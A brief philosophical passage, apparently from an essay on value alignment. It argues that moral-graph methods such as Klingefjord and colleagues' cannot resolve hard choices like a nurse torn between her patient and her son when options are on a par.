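Even a complete record of someone's reasons may not determine what she should do. The nurse torn between her patient and her son has good reasons on both sides and must choose within the next minute. If her options are on a par, in Chang's sense, then neither value is wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues leave out the conflicts they can't resolve, about 4% of cases, and leave these to the discretion of the system using the graph. Where the arrows run in a circle, they suggest a vote or separate models for different people, but none of these approaches would help the nurse make her choice.
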